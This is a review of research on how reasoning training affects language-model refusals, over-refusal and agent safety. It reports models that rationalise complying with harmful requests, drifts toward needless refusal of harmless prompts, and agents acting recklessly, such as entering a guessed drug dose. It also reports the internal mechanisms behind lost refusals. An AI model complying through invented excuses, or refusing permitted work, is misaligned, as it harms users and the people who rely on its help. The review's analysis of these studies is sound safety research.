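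In the run with REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO, the harmful rate on BeaverTails fell by 25 points, but the mean harm score barely moved, from 2.90 to 2.76. The HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful, so the model may have become vaguer rather than readier to refuse. The study had no refusal classifier, which would have settled this. The main text gives the run's starting model as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the table of accuracy scores lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If the table were right, the harmful rate would have risen by 25 points in this run and by about 4 points on average over the six runs. The GSM8K scores support the main text, since the trained model got 66.2 per cent, close to the Math model's 65.6 and far below the Instruct model's 91.4.

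### Why the pooled test does not establish safety

Cho and colleagues used one-sided tests of whether harm had increased, with no change as the null hypothesis. For RLVR, the p-value was 1.000 for the harmful rate and 0.971 for the harm score. These high p-values mean only that the data give no sign of an increase. Showing that RLVR is safe would require a confidence interval for the change in harm that lies below the largest tolerable increase.

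The pooled interval, from −4.1 to −2.3 points, lies below any such margin. But it describes the average over these six runs, including the two Math runs, and treats the prompts as the only source of random variation. Someone planning a new RLVR run wants to know what would happen to a new model. If the six runs count as six observations, the 95 per cent interval for the average change is much wider, from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 7. For the 32-billion-parameter model alone, the interval is a rise of 1.6 to 6.4 points, and the same one-sided test would have reported harm.

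The harm scores also average out. The pooled change of −0.019 combines a fall of 0.21 for the model trained on code with a rise of 0.19 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Unequal gains and the prompt template

The comparison between RLVR and SFT is fairest among the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. RLVR raised the harmful rate by 4 points, while SFT raised it by 15 and 34 points in the other two models. But the RLVR model's reasoning barely improved. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent, and it solved one more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The SFT models reached 92 to 93 per cent on MATH-500 and solved more than half of the AIME problems. A model that has barely changed should keep most of its refusals, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of how much the model learned.

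The run on Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence. It raised MATH-500 accuracy from 64.6 to 78.2 per cent, while the harmful rate rose by only 2.6 points. But that model had only been pretrained, so we can learn little from it about what happens to refusals that developers have deliberately trained.

The prompts also complicate the safety results. In training and in the safety tests, Cho and colleagues began the model's own turn with "Let's think step by step". The model therefore can't open its reply to the scam request with a refusal and has to continue from a phrase that suggests it has started on the task. The prompts also leave out the system message and special markers of the usual chat format, in which an instruction-tuned model learned to refuse. Both choices could make refusals less frequent before and after training, and they could affect the SFT models more, since those learned to reason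 in a different format. When the researchers removed the phrase for the trained 32-billion-parameter model, its harm scores changed. They did not repeat this for the model before training, so the effect of the phrase on the measured rise is unknown.

### The Safety Tax study

Huang and colleagues looked at two successive stages: training a chat model to reason, and then training the result to be safe. They skipped the first stage by downloading finished reasoning models, mainly s1.1-32B. For the second they used SFT on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers, for five passes through the data. They tried two datasets. SafeChain has long reasoning before each answer. DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, has a short fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then put 1,000 other harmful questions from BeaverTails to each model and had a moderation model judge the answers. All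 figures are per cent, and GPQA is a set of science questions at doctoral level:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

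Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training raised a chat model's average accuracy by about 23 points and its rate of harmful answers by about 44 points. Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset then removed nearly all the harmful answers, but left the model less accurate than before reasoning training. Using the SafeChain dataset instead lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model. They call the lost accuracy the "safety tax".

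Two other reasoning models showed a similar pattern, with exceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B initially gave harmful answers to 50.7 per cent of the questions and LIMO to 29.5 per cent. DirectRefusal brought both rates below 7 per cent but lowered each model's GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. With SafeChain, LIMO's rate of harmful answers rose slightly to 30.5 per cent, and its GPQA accuracy fell by 8 points. The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point of accuracy with SafeChain, or two questions, but its rate of harmful answers fell only to 42.1 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that its accuracy fell so little because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model.

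The rise in harm after reasoning training is well supported, because Cho and colleagues also tested s1.1-32B, using different prompts and a different judge, and found a rise of 40 points on BeaverTails. The explanation for the loss of accuracy after safety training is less well supported. *Safety Tax* has no control model given the same amount of further SFT on 1,000 examples unrelated to safety, and DirectRefusal's short fixed thoughts may have trained the model to stop reasoning early. *Safety Tax* also doesn't measure over-refusal, which matters for a model trained only on refusals. Its moderation model applies a strict standard, and marked one answer as harmful that only names a Spanish swear word. Other ways of training for safety may reduce accuracy less. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that rewarding safety through reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning.

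### What separates SFT from RLVR

All three of Huang and colleagues' reasoning models came from SFT on reasoning traces, not reinforcement learning. The developers of s1.1 and LIMO used small, selected sets of traces. The DeepSeek model is distilled, meaning it was trained by SFT on a stronger model's output. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek trained its distilled models on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, without any reinforcement learning. So although Huang and colleagues describe R1's reinforcement learning as the inspiration for their two stages, their results concern SFT on reasoning traces. They therefore don't contradict the results of Cho and colleagues, whose SFT models also became much more harmful.

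*Retaining by Doing* supports the contrast with a better-controlled experiment. The researchers started from the same chat models and trained them on the same task, either with GRPO and a correctness reward of 1 or 0, or with SFT on correct answers from a larger model. They then measured the average change on tests of other abilities. The task closest to reasoning was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle:

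| Model and training | Gain on Countdown, in points | Average change on other tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Here GRPO taught the model more and damaged it less, so less learning can't explain the smaller damage. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, since removing it made little difference except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Like the *RL's Razor* team, the researchers credit training on responses the model has just written. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused a lot of forgetting when the initial model wrote them all, but much less when the model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

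Two of the other tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, measure safety, but the published averages combine them with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. In the Llama run with GRPO, both safety scores could have fallen by 5 points without changing the published average if the other three scores had risen by about 4 points each. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a collapse in safety than against a small loss.

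Some results seem to count against a clean split between the two methods. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongREJECT. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 5 per cent for the models they were trained from. Two of the nine count as products of reinforcement learning alone. But NVIDIA trained one of these, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, from a distilled DeepSeek model, so it had already been through SFT on reasoning traces. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, is a more serious counterexample, but how serious depends on whether it started from a chat model or a pretrained one, and Yong and Bach list its origin only as Qwen3. They also used a low threshold for harm, counting any answer that scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2 can mean a mostly unhelpful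 answer with one relevant detail, and Cho and colleagues' classifier would probably rate many such answers harmless.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of behaviour. Compared with instruction-tuned models, models trained with GRPO had a higher average toxicity score (31.4 per cent against 17.7), agreed with stereotypes more often (14.4 per cent against 4.9) and refused more harmless questions about ethics (15.8 per cent against 0.5). SFT models had an even higher toxicity score (41.9 per cent) and refused 82.7 per cent of the ethics questions, but agreed with stereotypes no more often than the instruction-tuned models. A test of only harmful requests would have missed the rise in needless refusals.

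The study is less informative about what GRPO itself does. One of its GRPO models, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was trained from a distilled DeepSeek model, but Kini and colleagues compare it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepScaleR's KL divergence from the Qwen model on neutral toxicity prompts was 346, close to the distilled model's 357, so much of the drift could have come from distillation. They tested refusal of harmful requests only on distilled models, which had a safety score of 20 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the instruction-tuned ones.

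On present evidence, SFT on another model's reasoning traces often severely damages refusals. RLVR on an already safe chat model seems to do much less damage, but the best direct estimates, from Cho and colleagues' three runs, are small increases in harm. A developer who adds evaluators to a correctness reward should therefore expect refusals to change somewhat even if the added evaluators have no effect.

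### The refusal cliff

A model that complies with the scam request after reasoning training may no longer recognize the request as harmful, or may recognize it and comply anyway. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tried to find out which by looking inside reasoning models. At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to choose the next token. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the hidden state $h_j$ at token $j$ whether the model is going to refuse:

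$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from 256 training examples of refusals of harmful requests and ordinary replies to harmless ones. The probe classified more than 95 per cent of held-out examples correctly.

Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token from the start of a harmful prompt to the end of the model's reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose to about the level seen in safer models of the same family and plateaued. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning before the answer begins. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refused reliably, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

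The closing markers are nearly the same in every response, so the drop probably depends on information carried over from earlier tokens. A model has hundreds of attention heads, each of which copies selected information from earlier positions into the current one. Yin and colleagues isolated each head's output at the point of the drop and scored it with the probe. Most heads had little effect or made refusal more likely, but a few, mainly in the later layers, made it much less likely. When they switched off about 3 per cent of heads, chosen by this score, harmful answers fell below 10 per cent. The two distilled models they studied most closely had started at 31 and 32 per cent on JailbreakBench, a set of direct harmful requests.

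Switching heads off is an intervention, so it gives better evidence of a cause than the probe scores do. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that one head can serve several purposes, that other parts of the network can compensate for a missing head, and that removing too many makes the text break down. A safety classifier would count broken text as harmless, so a low harmful rate needs a matching check that ordinary answers are still coherent. Their analysis leaves out the network's other main components, the layers that process each token separately.

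The probe may partly detect a harmful topic instead of an intention to refuse, because all its examples of refusal involve harmful requests and its other examples involve harmless ones. A high score during the reasoning would then mean only that the model has identified the request as harmful. When asked directly, the reasoning models that Yong and Bach tested labelled 95 to 99 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe, yet they helped with many of them. In 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers, the preceding reasoning contained an excuse, for example that the user might be a security professional or a novelist. To test whether the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite 102 such sentences without them. The original sentences had shifted the model's internal state toward compliance and away from detecting harm, whereas the rewritten ones had almost no effect.

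### Other accounts of where refusals fail

More recent work places the failure at the start of the reasoning. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared distilled DeepSeek reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters with instruction-tuned models of the same families. They measured a refusal signal using directions in the hidden state that they had linked to refusal in the instruction-tuned models. The signal was fairly similar in both kinds of model while they processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, usually a word such as "Okay", it dropped in the reasoning models. The gap widened in all three pairs, though much less in the 7-billion-parameter pair.

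They also forced the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety", which cut harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter one. This result makes the choice of prompt in Cho and colleagues' tests seem more important, because those researchers also supplied the opening words.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models differ in when their reasoning settles whether they refuse or comply. They took prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, and let the model finish ten times from there. In the distilled 8-billion-parameter model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the model complied almost every time when its reasoning opened with the model itself trying to work out how someone might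 do it, but refused in all 15 attempts when the opening described someone else asking. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning and explicit safety reasoning, the outcome developed more gradually.

An early failure and a late one are compatible if the opening words steer the model toward helping while it still detects that the request is harmful. But none of these studies followed a model through RLVR, so they can't show that rewarding correct answers creates the cliff or the early drop. The distilled models don't cleanly test even the effect of SFT on refusals. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, DeepSeek built the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, not from the chat models that *First Token Matters* uses for comparison, so the distilled models may never have had some of the refusals they seem to have lost.

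Model size is another limit. The 2026 work covers models only up to 14 billion parameters and finds the main drop at the start of the reasoning, so it doesn't replicate the cliff on larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, but they tracked its answers sentence by sentence and did not apply Yin and colleagues' probe. It is still unknown whether the cliff appears in much larger models or in chat models trained only with verifiable rewards.

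## Experiments that reward safety alongside other goals

Training only for correct answers doesn't reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests. One fix is to add harmful prompts to the training set and reward the model for handling them safely. Models trained this way usually give far fewer harmful answers, but the effect on their other abilities is less clear. Their mathematics and science scores often don't fall when the safety training uses reinforcement learning. Their willingness to answer harmless requests is more likely to suffer, and several studies that report little or no loss did not test it. A good test would check whether a model that declines the scam request will still write a text message warning an elderly woman about callers who ask for her bank codes.

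### A safety reward for reasoning models

*Beyond SFT* compares two ways of training a model on the safety prompts in STAR-1, a dataset of about 1,000 prompts with safe reasoning and answers. The first is SFT on the dataset's responses. In the second, the model writes its own responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference model, scores the reasoning and the answer together. The reward has no answer checker, so any change in mathematical performance is a side effect of the safety training.

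The study has two measures of safety. For AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, a different reward model rates each answer from 0 to 1. The AIR-Bench score is the share of risky requests that the model refuses, according to GPT-4o. The other columns give accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 |
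| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 |

Reinforcement learning gave the highest safety scores for both models, but its advantage in reasoning is much less certain. GPQA has 198 questions, so reinforcement learning improved the DeepSeek model's score by less than one question and beat SFT by about four. For Qwen3-8B, SFT was slightly ahead on GPQA. These results are consistent with neither method doing much damage to reasoning with this dataset. Other datasets did more damage. For example, SFT on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's AIME score from 74 to 60 per cent.

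The researchers also measured the DeepSeek model's uncertainty about its next word, or entropy, at points of reflection such as "wait" or "hmm". On unsafe prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 bits to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it barely changed (3.12 to 3.00), while SFT lowered it to 2.73. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning discouraged the model from exploring harmful plans but left it free to explore in mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model and doesn't show that the change in entropy caused the change in safety.

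The larger gap is in the safety tests, which include no harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### WaltzRL

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, used a reward that accounts for needless refusals. Their method, WaltzRL, trains two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct together, one as a conversation model and the other as a feedback model. The conversation model drafts an answer, then the feedback model labels the draft as unsafe, a needless refusal or neither, and writes advice. If the feedback model finds a fault, the conversation model sees the advice and revises its answer once. For the warning message, the conversation model might first refuse because the request mentions bank codes, and the feedback model should point out that the message protects the reader.

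The conversation model earns 1 if a judge finds its answer neither unsafe nor needlessly refusing, and 0 otherwise. Safety therefore can't make up for refusing a harmless request, as it could in a weighted sum. The feedback model's reward is

$$R_f = \alpha R_{\text{improve}} R_{\text{label}} + \lambda R_{\text{label}} + \gamma R_{\text{format}}$$

where $R_{\text{improve}}$ is the revised answer's reward minus the draft's, $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the model's two verdicts match the judge's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for output that a program can read. Multiplying the first two terms is a form of gating, so helpful advice earns nothing if the diagnosis was wrong. Without this gate, the feedback model's diagnoses became less accurate. Training has two stages. The feedback model first learns alone, and then both models learn together with $\lambda$ set to 0.

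The training prompts were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and harmless but sensitive questions from OR-Bench. The table averages three tests of harmful requests and two of harmless ones, in per cent:

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0 | 29.8 |
| Two untrained copies with feedback | 13.4 | 12.7 |
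| One model, reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| One model, reinforcement learning and a safety filter | 5.3 | 14.9 |
| WaltzRL | 3.7 | 7.6 |

The filter, Llama Guard 4, replaces suspicious content with a refusal, so it reduces harmful responses but increases needless refusals. WaltzRL reduced both. It cut needless refusals by 18.1 points, but a single model trained with the same reward and no feedback partner cut them by 17.1. The reward and the harmless prompts it was applied to therefore seem to account for most of this reduction. The feedback partner mainly helped against harmful requests.

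It is less clear how far the drop in needless refusals carries over to new prompts. On OR-Bench, these refusals fell from 45.3 to 9.9 per cent, but the model had trained on prompts from the same collection. On the harmless prompts of FORTRESS, which supplied no training prompts, they fell only from 6.0 to 5.4 per cent. The safety gain did carry over, since unsafe answers to FORTRESS's harmful prompts fell from 40.4 to 6.2 per cent.

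General ability changed little. GPQA accuracy fell from 34.8 to 33.8 per cent, a difference of two questions, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval score fell from 37.2 to 35.3. Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to avoid both errors at once, but they did not reward correct reasoning or test mathematics, so their results provide little evidence about combining safety with reasoning training.

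### Mathematics, values and tutoring

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, included correct answers among their objectives. They used a variant of DPO in which the model has one shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each head is trained on preference pairs for its own objective, such as accuracy or engagement, and all the pairs update the shared body. When the model answers, it takes a weighted average of the heads' scores for each possible next token. Users can change the weights without retraining.

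They tested three areas: competition mathematics, "human values" and Python tutoring dialogues. An answer checker scored accuracy in mathematics, a calibrated judge model scored engagement, and reward models scored the values. For tutoring, they simulated the student's next turn and scored that. Higher is better throughout:

| Area | Measure | Before | DPO on pooled pairs | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
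| Mathematics | Accuracy | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics | Engagement | 0.501 | 0.716 | 0.873 |
| Values | Helpfulness | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.639 |
| Values | Honesty | 0.304 | 0.306 | 0.369 |
| Values | Truthfulness | 0.189 | 0.201 | 0.248 |
| Tutoring | Accuracy | 0.656 | 0.704 | 0.689 |
| Tutoring | Engagement | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.451 |

No measure fell below its starting value, although the separate heads had slightly lower tutoring accuracy than pooled training. Separation helped most when objectives conflicted. On data where helpfulness and honesty preferences disagreed, pooled DPO lowered helpfulness to 0.340 and honesty to 0.073, while the separate heads improved both.

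The table describes a different trained model for each area. Another model, trained on five objectives at once across mathematics and values but not tutoring, also improved on all five, though very unevenly. Engagement rose from 0.501 to 0.859, but mathematical accuracy rose by only 1.4 points and helpfulness and honesty by about 0.6 points each.

To raise accuracy further, Shen, Xia and colleagues had an evaluator choose among candidate steps while the model was answering. When an accuracy evaluator guided an untrained tutoring model, accuracy rose from 0.640 to 0.713, but engagement fell by about a fifth, from 0.338 to 0.266. Choosing steps for accuracy alone can therefore make conversation worse. The study doesn't show what happens to refusals, because its "values" are helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and its evaluation included no harmful requests.

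### The cost in harmless requests

Two studies tested safety-trained reasoning models on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and both found severe over-refusal. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested two safety-trained variants of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The original model wrongly refused 1.6 per cent of the safe prompts, while SafePATH refused 41.2 per cent and a variant trained on STAR-1 refused 36.4 per cent.

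The STAR-1 variant has the same starting model and safety data as the SFT run in *Beyond SFT*, where that run appeared successful with almost no downside. The study's reinforcement learning model refused risky requests even more often. It may have stayed willing to answer harmless ones, but a high refusal rate on AIR-Bench can't show that.

These refusals also did not make the variants completely safe. Neither variant gave a harmful answer when the input stated the harmful request outright. When they had to infer the harmful aim from information spread across the input, SafePATH gave harmful answers 18 per cent of the time and the STAR-1 variant 45 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for the original model. If the variants had learned to react to dangerous wording more than to purpose, they would both refuse the message that warns about bank codes and miss a scam whose parts look innocent.

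*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in s1.1-7B, which originally refused none of the safe XSTest prompts. The model refused 50.8 per cent of them after SFT on STAR-1, 50.2 per cent after SFT on DirectRefusal (the dataset from the Safety Tax study), and 18.8 per cent after SFT on R1-ACT. R1-ACT includes harmless prompts with reasoning that explains why they are harmless.

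They then trained on only ten examples from each dataset, which raised the average safety score from 38 per cent to between 88 and 98 per cent. This suggests that the model already had the knowledge it needed to refuse. But with ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, needless refusals rose to 56.2 per cent. The comparison changes both the amount of data and its content, so it can't prove that the lack of harmless examples caused the increase. It is consistent with the WaltzRL results, where training on harmless prompts coincided with fewer needless refusals.

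### Rewriting safety data to reduce the safety tax

Xie and colleagues mainly study the loss of reasoning ability during safety training. They suspected that safety datasets cause this loss because other models wrote them, in a style far from the target model's own. In their method, distribution-grounded refinement, the target model rewrites each example's reasoning and answer in its own words before SFT. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task itself, a filter restores the original text.

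The untrained s1.1-7B averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and 38.3 per cent on three safety tests. After SFT, the averages in per cent were:

| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

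Rewriting the data recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of that lost with STAR-1. It also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model, where average reasoning accuracy fell from 68.4 to 47.0 per cent with the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 60.1 per cent with the rewritten version. However, the rewritten data protected that model less well against jailbreaks, scoring 82.0 per cent for safety on WildJailbreak, compared with 91.6 per cent for the original data.

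Training on STAR-1 lowered s1.1-7B's reasoning accuracy by 17 points, yet the same dataset had little effect on reasoning in *Beyond SFT*. Both studies ran five passes through the data, but Xie and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. They also limited each response to 5,000 tokens, whereas the other study allowed about 32,000, and the starting models were different. The safety tax therefore depends partly on how developers train and test their models, so a figure from one setup is a poor guide to results in another.

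The evidence for the proposed cause is mixed. As the researchers added more unmodified safety data, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less similar to its original answers, and accuracy fell. But a model that starts getting problems wrong will write different answers, so this correlation would appear whatever caused the drop in accuracy. The rewriting experiment is better evidence because it changes the data directly. However, rewriting also replaces DirectRefusal's short, identical thoughts with more varied ones, and that alone might stop the model from learning to cut its reasoning short.

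Training on the rewritten DirectRefusal data with QLoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of weights, gave the best results, with 59.2 per cent on reasoning and 98.7 per cent on safety. The matching run on unmodified data is a poor comparison because it left all three safety scores unchanged, which suggests that it hardly trained the model. Xie and colleagues did not publish over-refusal rates for models trained on rewritten data, so their remedy might preserve reasoning but still leave a model that refuses half of the safe prompts in XSTest.

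### Separate rewards for harmless prompts

Two further methods use reinforcement learning to reduce over-refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier safety training with reinforcement learning only partly reduces the problem because it gives the reasoning and the answer the same reward. If an answer is unsafe, training also discourages all the reasoning that led to it, so the model learns to abandon risky lines of thought early. In mathematics, by contrast, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. The paper proposes giving the reasoning and the answer competing rewards, so that the model can think through a risky request and still answer safely. It reports less over-refusal in SEAR-1.5B, a model trained with this method.

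*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) adds three rewards for harmless prompts. They reward reasoning that identifies the request as harmless and goes on to the task, an answer consistent with that reasoning, and an answer that is correct and helpful. A model would earn none of these rewards for recognizing that the warning message is harmless and then refusing to write it. Because the design rewards correct answers on harmless prompts and safe answers on harmful ones, it comes close to the combination that developers of reasoning models need.

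### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Refusal matters less when a model works as an agent, using tools to act for a user. Many dangerous situations start with a legitimate request, as when an agent asked to free up disk space deletes the wrong files. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied 144 such tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark. One language model simulates the tools, and another scores the agent's actions separately for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

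Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters using DPO on records of 27 models attempting the tasks. Half the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the evaluator that scored the test runs was never the one that chose the training pairs. The original models were already unsafe because they tended to act at the first opportunity. When a user asked for "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug for a patient, Qwen2.5-7B guessed the new dose and entered it in the record. After safety training, it asked which dose the user meant.

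To see whether this caution would last, Plaut trained the safer models again, this time for helpfulness. If $S$ is the safety score after the training named in its subscript, the share of the safety gain that persists is

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

When models were trained for safety and then for helpfulness, the share of the safety gain that remained averaged 0.84 at both strengths of regularization, where 1 means the second stage left safety unchanged and 0 means it erased the gain. Individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. In the reverse order, the share of the helpfulness gain that remained averaged only 0.11 and 0.04 at the two strengths. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety gain.

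The same experiments showed a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, with changes in the two negatively correlated across all training sequences ($R^2$ = 0.77). Some of this correlation is expected, since most runs trained for one goal or the other. Stronger evidence of a trade-off is that training on both goals at once gave a point on the same line, whereas a better strategy would have given one above it.

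The tasks don't force a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. One evaluator rated GPT-5.1 at 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness, and Phi 4, one of the four starting models, at 1.74 and 2.69. GPT-5.1, whose attempts were in the training data, was therefore much safer than Phi 4 and almost as helpful.

### Why training missed the better strategy

The way Plaut chose training pairs offers one explanation. For the combined goal, the preferred attempt had to beat the rejected one by at least 2 points on the average of the two scores. Since the average can't exceed 3, the rejected attempt had to average 1 or less. The following table applies this rule to the typical scores that Plaut lists for each kind of behaviour:

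| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Place in the combined pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information, then act safely | 3 | 3 | 3 | Preferred to attempts averaging 1 or less |
| Offer the user clear options without acting | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | Preferred to attempts averaging 0.5 or less |
| Complete the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 | Absent, or preferred to a complete failure |
| Refuse outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | Absent |
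| Fail while acting unsafely | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1.5 | Often rejected |

With these scores, the model learns that careful success, the best strategy, is better than dangerous failure, but no pair compares it with outright refusal or reckless success. Some pairs even favour an unsafe success. Lowering the required gap from 2 to 1.5 would add pairs that compare careful success with outright refusal. Training on safety alone can't add them, because careful success and refusal both score 3 on safety.

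Other explanations are possible. The rule left only 2,093 and 3,580 combined pairs from the two evaluators, compared with more than 10,000 for each single goal, and three passes through the smaller sets may not have made up for this. Many of the stored attempts also came from stronger models. A 7-billion-parameter model may rarely produce the careful strategy itself, and DPO does not let it try the strategy and be rewarded for success. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, the amount of data or a real conflict between the goals.

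### RUBAS

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, gave agents that chance. They trained with GRPO on the agent's own attempts and scored each attempt on four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe final response and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist for every task, and programs checked all the items except refusals, which needed a judge model. The main part of the reward is

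$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i (2p_i - 1)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the weighted share of items that the attempt satisfies in dimension $i$, and $w_i$ is the dimension's weight. Agents that left out their reasoning before the final response lost 0.6, because the researchers worried that a model would stop reasoning as a shortcut to looking safe.

They compared this reward with a simple rule about refusals and tool calls, and with DPO on pairs chosen by the RUBAS reward. In the table, risk is the average of four tests of unsafe agent behaviour, and tool use is accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, both in per cent:

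| Model | Training | Risk | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Simple rule | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | DPO | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | RUBAS | 24.8 | 82.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None | 37.1 | 68.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | RUBAS | 28.2 | 71.0 |

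RUBAS greatly reduced risk in the Qwen models, but their tool-use scores fell by 4.2 and 2.8 points. The test had about 2,500 cases, so the 4.2-point drop is too large to be explained by the choice of cases. GLM-4.7-Flash became both safer and better at using tools, but its risk fell much less than the Qwen models' did. The four-part reward clearly beat the simple rule on Qwen3-8B, but on Qwen3-14B it was only 1.6 points ahead in safety. The four-part reward had its clearest advantage on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the simple rule and a reward from a single safety judge both ruined the model.

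After DPO, Qwen3-14B had the lowest risk score in the table, but it could hardly make a tool call, so it could do little harm. This failure is weak evidence against DPO in general, because Qwen3-8B wrote the preference pairs for all three models and DPO used the same learning rate as GRPO.

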